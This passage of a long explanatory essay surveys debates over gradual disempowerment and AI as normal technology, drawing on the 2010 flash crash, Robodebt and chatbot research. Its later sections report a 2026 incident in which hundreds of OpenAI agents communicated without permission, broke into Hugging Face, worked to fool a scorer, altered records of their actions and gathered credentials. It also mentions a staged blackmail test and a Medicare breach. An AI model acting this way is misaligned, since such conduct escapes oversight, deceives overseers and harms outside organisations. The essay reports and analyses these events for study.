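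Many of the steps in gradual disempowerment would not count as harms. People would welcome lower crime, cheaper goods and faster public services, and a regulator with a complete record of AI incidents might see nothing wrong. Gradual disempowerment therefore gives less support than accumulative risk does to the idea that today's harms might add up to catastrophe. Like Critch's production web, it also depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, which here includes government and policing.

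### Erosion and repair

Both papers make their case in words. A toy example, with invented figures, shows what the case depends on. Suppose a society has a *buffer*, made up of whatever helps it absorb a shock, such as savings, spare parts, competent officials and trust. One shock arrives each year, and the society fails if the shock is larger than the buffer. Small shocks are common and large ones rare. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, then

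chance of failure in a given year = e^(−buffer).

A buffer of 8 gives a yearly risk of about 0.03%, or one in 3,000. Suppose that AI harms erode the buffer by 0.25 each year, after repairs. The last column of the table shows what happens if repair catches up with erosion after five years.

| **Year** | **Buffer if erosion continues** | **Yearly risk if erosion continues** | **Yearly risk if repair catches up in year 5** |
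|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 6.75 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.41% | 0.12% |
| 15 | 4.25 | 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 3 | 5.0% | 0.12% |

If erosion continues, the yearly risk after 20 years is about 150 times the starting risk, even though the shocks are no larger. Each year's loss raises the risk by only 28%, and the yearly risk stays below half a percent for the first ten years, so the decline would be easy to ignore. Over the 20 years, the chance of failing at least once is about 20%, compared with 0.7% for a society whose buffer stays at 8.

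If repair keeps pace with erosion from the start, the risk doesn't rise. If repair takes five years to catch up, the risk settles at a higher but still small level. The outcome depends on the difference between the rates of erosion and repair, and even a long list of AI harms gives information only about erosion.

The example leaves out feedback, which could work in either direction. A society with less trust may find other damage harder to repair, so the buffer erodes faster as it shrinks. Or people may become alarmed as the buffer shrinks and repair it faster. The figures would describe existential risk only if "failure" meant a collapse with no recovery.

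*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a more formal model that allows for both decline and stability. In the model, AI assistance replaces some of the exploration that keeps people able to adapt. If reliance on AI stays below a critical level, a sufficiently capable group can remain capable indefinitely. Above that level, its ability to adapt declines. Even with moderate reliance, a group whose ability to adapt falls below a certain minimum keeps declining, although a better stable state still exists. Current performance is a poor guide to whether a group is declining, because the group can do well at familiar tasks while losing the ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

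### Would people let it happen?

The main objection to both accounts is that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He calls the accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that they assume technology follows its own course and society merely adjusts to it. In his view, they show people sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have behaved in the past.

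The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other protesters have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and some people have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Jedlička expects more such resistance, partly because many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. He also cites *reactance*, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to get it back.

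Differences between countries are another reason to doubt a single global decline. The European Union has strong protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues, who describe disempowerment as global and permanent, worry that countries that hold back on AI will lose power to those that don't. These differences protect humanity only if a cautious country can stay independent without matching its rivals' use of AI.

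Jedlička overstates his case when he says that these accounts include only harmful feedback. Kasirzadeh draws rising risk as a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and she raises the open question of when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it, and they devote a section to countermeasures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. But Jedlička is right that neither paper works out how organized resistance would change the result.

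By his own account, the machine-breakers he cites often had only a short-lived direct impact. The Hollywood writers had some power because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of need will disappear. They also think that a state with advanced AI surveillance could stop protests before they spread. If they are right, resistance will work best early on, and past successes are a poor guide to what people could achieve once nobody needs their labor.

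Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI causes enough upheaval to change the course of AI. This could happen before such AI exists, and might prevent anyone from building it. But the upheaval might not repair the damage. In the toy example, a revolt could rebuild the buffer or be the shock that exceeds it. His critique suggests that the future is harder to predict, but doesn't show that it will be safer. He accepts that the conflict could be violent, that a government which crushed it might emerge stronger, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

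### A cascade that stopped in five seconds

Two real cases offer a limited test of how harms spread and how people correct them. The first is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed in minutes after a years-long move to automated trading.

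That afternoon an investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a loop in which other traders reacted to the sales by trading more, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

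Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors with a longer-term reason to sell, including the one using this program, sold about 80,000 contracts then, 13 times as many as in the same period on the three previous days. Similar investors bought only about 50,000. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, and Chin puts the temporary loss across the market at almost $1 trillion.

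At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. According to the regulators' report, a pause gives traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset (summary reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The Dow closed down 348 points (*SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

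The crash went through perturbation, spread and amplification in less than a quarter of an hour. A model of the market that contained only the reinforcing loop would have predicted something much worse, which supports Jedlička's complaint. But the exchange had installed the brake in advance, and it covered only the contracts. Just as it paused trading in them, a second shortage of buyers was beginning in the shares of individual companies. Recovery also needed investors who still had money and a reason to buy. In the 2040 story no such outsiders remain, because the markets, the power supply and the governments fail together.

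The recovery also did not show whether the same five-second pause would work in another crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the regulators' report contained no specific recommendations for preventing one. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee that later advised the regulators found the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news had set off the selling.

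### A harm that took years to stop

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used simple automation rather than AI in today's sense. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and claims benefits. The software averages that income over all 26 fortnights, wrongly treating the person as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then demands money back from someone who reported everything correctly.

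The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the Robodebt scheme. The Independent reported that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest. According to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*, an official inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

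In 2019 a federal court ruled Robodebt unlawful. The next year the government reduced the debts to zero, the prime minister apologized, and the victims' class action was settled for A$751 million in repayments and A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, then heard 115 witnesses. In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission's evidence about senior officials led to an appeal and, in September 2025, to a further A$475 million in compensation. RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. Victims could register late for a share of the new settlement until May 15, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class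 action settlement*.

Robodebt supports Jedlička in that people fought back and won. It also shows how slow repair can be, even in a rich democracy with independent courts. Stopping the scheme took about four years, and compensating its victims took more than a decade. A society could tolerate such delays if these schemes were rare, but if agencies automated many kinds of decisions at once, new errors could arise faster than courts dealt with the old ones.

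Robodebt is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, who count officials' ability to question and refuse orders among the protections that automation would remove. The scheme's human officials gave little protection. The inquiry found that some senior ones had known the scheme was probably unlawful and had covered up advice saying so. The protection came from people the welfare department did not control, including judges, the victims' lawyers and the commissioner. An official's power to refuse an order may therefore matter less than an outsider's power to overrule the official. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about losing this outside protection, since they expect AI to do some of the writing and interpreting of the law.

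Robodebt did grave harm, but harm of this kind threatens civilization only if it leaves society less able to withstand something else. Researchers could look for such an effect by checking, for example, whether people who had received false debt notices were less willing than other welfare recipients to follow official health advice when the pandemic arrived in 2020. A large difference would support accumulative risk. Finding none would suggest that even serious injustices can occur without making society more vulnerable to other dangers.

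Two recoveries aren't enough to show that societies usually recover. A global collapse would leave few people to study it, so most cases available for study are ones that societies survived. Jedlička himself warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing lessons only from cases that turned out well.

### Early evidence from chatbots

Research on disempowerment has begun with individuals, whose conversations with chatbots are easier to study than a whole economy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

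They looked for conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, replace the person's moral judgment, or take over decisions that should reflect the person's values. An AI model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for such a short scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In some of these cases, Claude agreed with people who thought conspirators were watching them. In others, people asked it what to say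 to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. Some later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use people's ratings to train chatbots, so training could reward the bad behavior it should correct. The regrets are evidence that some people notice the problem, but the conversation won't show that someone changed their mind if they never return to it.

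*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives one reason tests before release might miss small harms that add up. A chatbot that can only give advice has little power over someone who checks every answer, but more over someone who has stopped checking. A company might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding could become outdated as users come to trust the chatbot.

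These findings fall well short of showing gradual disempowerment, which is a loss of collective influence. A country could still have a working parliament if many of its citizens relied too heavily on chatbots, and it could lose control of its economy even if everyone used them sensibly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could connect the two problems. If people who let AI make their choices get more done than people who think for themselves, they may end up doing much of the important work, which would then drift away from human values.

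### From a possible path to a probability

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case like Kasirzadeh's or that of Kulveit and colleagues needs separate evidence for each step, because showing that AI can disrupt society is much easier than showing that nobody could stop the disruption or recover from it. Even a global disaster might leave survivors, since people live in many places and in different conditions. Handing decisions to AI is also not permanent disempowerment if people can still take the decisions back and have something to replace the AI with.

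Some newer accounts depend on many steps. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts with AI systems that direct resources to whatever attracts attention. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People lose the skill of making those decisions, then the ability to challenge them, and eventually the loss becomes irreversible. Each step is plausible, but if there were five, and each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have only a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But several different chains could lead to the same end, as Critch tried to show by retelling his production web with different details, so an unlikely step in one chain doesn't make the outcome unlikely.

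Papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe possible paths from undramatic beginnings to catastrophe. This answers the claim that slow or ordinary-looking dangers must stay limited, but neither paper calculates how likely the paths are. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, which is one researcher's judgment and not a result of their model.

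A better estimate would need measurements of both erosion and repair. For erosion, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Kasirzadeh wants bodies that oversee different sectors to share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Repair could be measured, drawing on the Robodebt case, by how long a wrongful automated decision stands before someone outside the agency overturns it. We should take the models more seriously if that time grew as governments automated more of their work, and worry less if it shrank.

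## 2025 and 2026: AI as normal technology, and the agent incidents

How quickly AI changes the economy and the state partly determines whether courts, regulators and voters can repair its damage as fast as it accumulates. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized the pause letter in 2023, expect the large changes to take decades. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. The essay is the most developed case against planning around superintelligence, and it doesn't assume that AI is weak or harmless.

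Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed whole economies, and not with a new species that has its own aims. Some readers took the word to mean "dull". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they denied that their point was "nothing to see here, move along". They wrote that powerful technologies have social effects nobody can predict from the technology alone. For example, the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users had surprised most observers. Narayanan (2026) made the point again in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that AI was not like "a hammer or a toothbrush". Their original essay is about how fast AI's effects arrive and how much control people have over them, and anyone who cites it to show that AI's dangers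 are small has misread it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a technology changes the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, and people and businesses decide whether to use them. In the last stage, *diffusion*, organizations and laws change to fit the technology. Invention can be quick, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories.

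Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do, including criminal risk scores like those from COMPAS, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Buyers have reason to be careful, since one hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The program AlphaZero could lose at chess without hurting anyone, and it taught itself the game in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a crash can kill.

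Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures on how many people have tried AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone can do as much as Bostrom supposed. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and prefer to ask about *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people owe most of their power to tools and organizations, and that AI is another tool that can add to it. They therefore expect AI to far outperform well-equipped people at few tasks, as it has in chess. They thought it would not do so at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against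 their own interests.

To prevent accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use, and giving each program only the access it needs. Email providers protect people from fraudulent messages by scanning incoming mail, not by trying to stop anyone from writing them. In the 2025 guide, they said that controlling AI without solving misalignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

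Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest meanwhile in *resilience*, the ability to absorb many kinds of harm and recover. They oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as allowing only a few companies to build powerful models. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, such measures would worsen problems that earlier technologies caused, such as inequality. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

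### The case that AI is not normal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the starkest opposing case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Training might similarly produce a system that behaves well only until it has other options. They argue that if such a system were far more capable than people, it would use the Earth's resources for its own ends. People would lose any fight over them, even if nobody can predict how, just as a beginner is sure to lose to a chess program but can't predict its moves. They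 conclude that governments must stop everyone from building superintelligence.

The argument in *The Problem* depends on AI far surpassing human ability, but not on when that happens. The paper cites the board game Go as evidence that AI needn't pause at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the best. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a Go program can practice millions of times without real-world consequences, while a system learning to run a hospital or an economy cannot.

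*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, appeared two weeks before their essay. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI agents take over the research at a fictional AI company and soon produce superintelligence. In one ending, the AI systems wipe out humanity. In the other, people slow AI development in time to prevent this. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

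They object that the pace of adoption depends on a technology's boldest users, not its most cautious ones. Hospitals may hesitate over a sepsis program, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The questions differ, so both figures could be right, but they give very different impressions of how far AI has spread through medicine. In any case, the AI 2027 scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model for its own research, and its staff already know how to do so.

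The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and monitoring can buy time, but expects them to fail against systems smarter than their overseers. Ordinary computer security assumes that some components, such as spam filters, won't deliberately work against their operators. Spy agencies can't assume this of their employees, so they investigate them as well as securing their buildings.

It also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, yet on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had shown that the new coronavirus would spread everywhere as it had in Wuhan. The critique acknowledges that it could instead have cited a scare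 that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. That doesn't undermine its narrower point that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as though it were safe.

The two groups disagree most clearly on four predictions.

| | **Narayanan and Kapoor** | **AI Futures Project** |
|---|---|---|
| **Large economic effects** | Take decades | Follow quickly once AI can do AI research |
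| **AI that improves AI** | A gradual increase that outside obstacles still limit | A loop, starting 2 to 10 years from 2025, that leads to superintelligence |
| **Forecasting** | AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams | No reason for a limit at the human level |
| **Control without alignment** | Enough | Enough only while AI is close to human level |

Economic data can't yet settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people have taken up AI unusually fast, which suggests low barriers to adoption, but that its effect on the whole economy is hard to find. That could mean slow diffusion, or it could be the start of a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates while companies reorganize and then rises.

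Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than people at forecasting is closer to being settled. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs and found a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie does not refute the prediction, but a small further improvement in AI forecasting could.

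The two sides agree about what is at stake with AI that improves AI. Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improving AI as an example. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

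### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation unintentionally tested the claim that control is enough. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI ran the models as agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

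According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, on a company system meant for something else. An internal team noticed some of this activity that month. When the agents' heavy use of the system caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not realize what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and they restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had set up another message board.

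Between July 10 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. An alert on July 19 prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found that its agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on July 21.

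Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is independent, but OpenAI had asked for a review of July 7 to 13 only, so the investigators did not judge the weeks in which the company missed the warning signs.

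The damage was modest considering how much access the agents gained, but the same skills could have done far more harm in a hospital's network. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

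The agents found a way to produce answers to the test within hours of finding one another, METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nearly all their effort went into making those answers look honestly earned to the automatic scorer, though most news reports said they had been looking for the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they also altered records of their own actions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the whole operation gained them nothing.

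This was the year's largest incident, but there were others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

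OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed some training, isolated its test systems more strictly, and used more computing power to monitor what agents write as they reason. Governments found that their laws fit the case poorly. Legislators had mostly assumed, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that the danger begins when a company releases a model. California's SB 53 did not cover the case. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained their models, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption in the AI Act covered such tests. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission still planned to formally investigate both companies.

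### Negligence, misalignment or a lack of generality

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many security specialists thought OpenAI had neglected basic precautions. There is plenty of evidence for this. OpenAI missed warnings in May and took a week to notice the attack, and it conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Negligence explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, since ordinary software such as a spreadsheet would not have attacked another company from the same badly guarded system.

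AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of misalignment. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and identified four patterns behind it:

- cheating to get a higher score;
- persisting with tasks that looked impossible;
- communicating without permission;
- taking on goals from other agents.

Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating, and both complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common as training went on. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went on to the next step. Another agent paused over the same question, and a fellow agent messaged it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline.

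Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group, a small, real example of the resource-gathering Bostrom had predicted. The incident was still far less extreme than the paperclip story. The agents were pursuing a test score, they often got in one another's way, and nothing suggests they meant to harm anyone. OpenAI had also set them a hacking test, and an agent that goes too far when asked to break into software may behave better when asked to book a flight. However, the Medicare case shows the problem was not confined to ExploitGym.

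In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, a student of AI alignment, reject the idea that such systems have gone rogue. They see a contradiction in fearing an all-powerful general intelligence that carries out a foolish command to the letter, because part of being generally intelligent is noticing when circumstances have made a plan absurd and then questioning it. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story that the context has already set in motion and can't step outside it. They would say the same of the Hugging Face agents and of an Anthropic model that, in a staged test, blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced, and they attribute such apparent rebellion to the limits of what the systems can do.

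This fits a strange fact about the break-in, that hundreds of agents spent days preparing to fool a check that did not exist. A person in their place might have stopped to ask whether it was worth the trouble. But the contradiction is less secure than Archer and Suhendra think. Embezzlers can reflect on their plans, and some decide to go ahead. If "general intelligence" includes good judgment by definition, then a generally intelligent AI can't go rogue, but that doesn't show that systems skilled at hacking and lacking such judgment are safe. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI still poses risks. A system that can break into a company without considering whether it should is a more worrying version of the stupid computers that Domingos complained about in 2015.

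Their essay is more persuasive as a warning about language. Amber Sinha makes a similar point in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), written a week after President Trump told the United Nations that he now preferred the name "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. Talk of a swarm that escaped can make people forget who was running the test. But the incident is alarming enough without those metaphors. A company gave persistent software some impossible tasks and too little supervision, and the software broke into another company.

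### How both causes can be real

The break-in needed both a badly guarded system and agents inclined to get around its limits, so the negligence and misalignment readings are compatible, though they are often presented as rivals. Better isolation would have stopped these agents, and agents that gave up when a task took them outside their instructions would have done no harm even in a badly guarded system. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 similarly involved both imperfect vision software and disabled automatic emergency braking.

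A calculation with invented figures shows how the two causes combine. If 1,200 agents each try 10 times to get around a limit, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of the 12,000 attempts, an average of 12 will succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^12,000, which is less than 0.001%. The table shows how that chance changes if the agents make a tenth as many attempts, or if the safeguards let through a tenth as many.

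| **Chance that every attempt fails** | **Safeguards stop 99.9%** | **Safeguards stop 99.99%** |
|---|---|---|
| **12,000 attempts** | Less than 0.001% | 30% |
| **1,200 attempts** | 30% | 89% |

In this calculation, making the agents better behaved and making the safeguards stronger help equally, and doing both helps most. Real agents also learn from one another's failures, so the true odds would be worse. The calculation also shows why a mundane cause can have a dramatic result. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts might be good enough against one careless employee, but it is almost certain to fail at least once over many thousands of attempts.

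Which cause to work on therefore depends on which is cheaper to reduce. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good on control than on alignment, because companies have not yet used existing control methods. They believe those methods would have prevented this incident, and OpenAI's record in May and June makes that plausible. Control's advantage may not last, because once a company has adopted the known methods, further improvements will be harder to find, and more capable agents will be more likely to succeed at each attempt.

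### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for common ground between security specialists and safety researchers. They wanted AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they run themselves. They still thought the incidents were mainly a security problem, and that the best response was to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defenses against each. But they no longer described control as easy, writing that it was "not a solved problem" and would keep pace with AI only if companies and governments invested enough in it.

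They also listed their mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had underplayed *jaggedness*, AI's tendency to be far better at some things than at others, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

The admission about development and testing is more serious for their thesis than the other two. When they summarized the thesis in 2025, they wrote that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and concluded that people could worry less about how fast capabilities improve. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. The thesis could still hold if a company deploys an agent whenever it runs one that can reach the internet, but then one important kind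 of deployment happens on the company's own schedule, without waiting for any hospital, bank or regulator to adopt anything.

Their error about precautions also matters for the wider argument, because the loss of control in July 2026 happened through carelessness. Critics who say the real danger is careless companies have often used that claim as a reason to worry less about loss of control.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that other parts of their view have held up, especially the *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that dangerous behavior appears in small incidents before it can cause a disaster, so society has time to respond. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from capable of serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was limited, and calls for a slowdown followed within weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan credit safety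 researchers with keeping up the pressure.

The break-in is evidence against the idea that the first serious sign of trouble must also be the last. It is weaker evidence that warnings will keep coming. Agents that hid their activities well would not appear in any list of incidents, so the list will always make agents look clumsy. These agents were clumsy enough to cause an outage, yet OpenAI took more than two months after the agents' first messages to understand what they were doing. In 2019, Christiano worried that people would fix the failures they could see and mistake the absence of further visible failures for safety. Whether that happens here depends on whether companies now look for misbehavior that causes no outage.

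### How fast cyber abilities moved

The essay's speed limits apply least to hacking. An AI system can practice breaking into copies of software the way AlphaZero practiced chess, and it can easily tell whether it has succeeded. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had already noted that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

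Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show how quickly this ability grew. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. The institute's hardest network imitates that of a well-protected company, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, never managed to take it over. On December 1 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both newer OpenAI models had taken over the network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

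The test was easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and nobody was defending the network. A company with an alert security team might have noticed and stopped them. Even so, both models did original security research, and the institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical" for cyber abilities. The weakest and strongest networks were eight months apart.

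Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help them. They wrote that they couldn't yet be certain whether attackers or defenders would gain more, but that "urgent action is warranted", a change of tone from the World Bank slides. Their theory of diffusion suggests why defenders might struggle. An attacker with $168 can start right away, but a hospital that wants to replace a vulnerable computer system has to find the money, test the new system and retrain its staff, which takes as long as diffusion usually does.

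## Autumn 2026: the calls for a slowdown and the charge of self-interest

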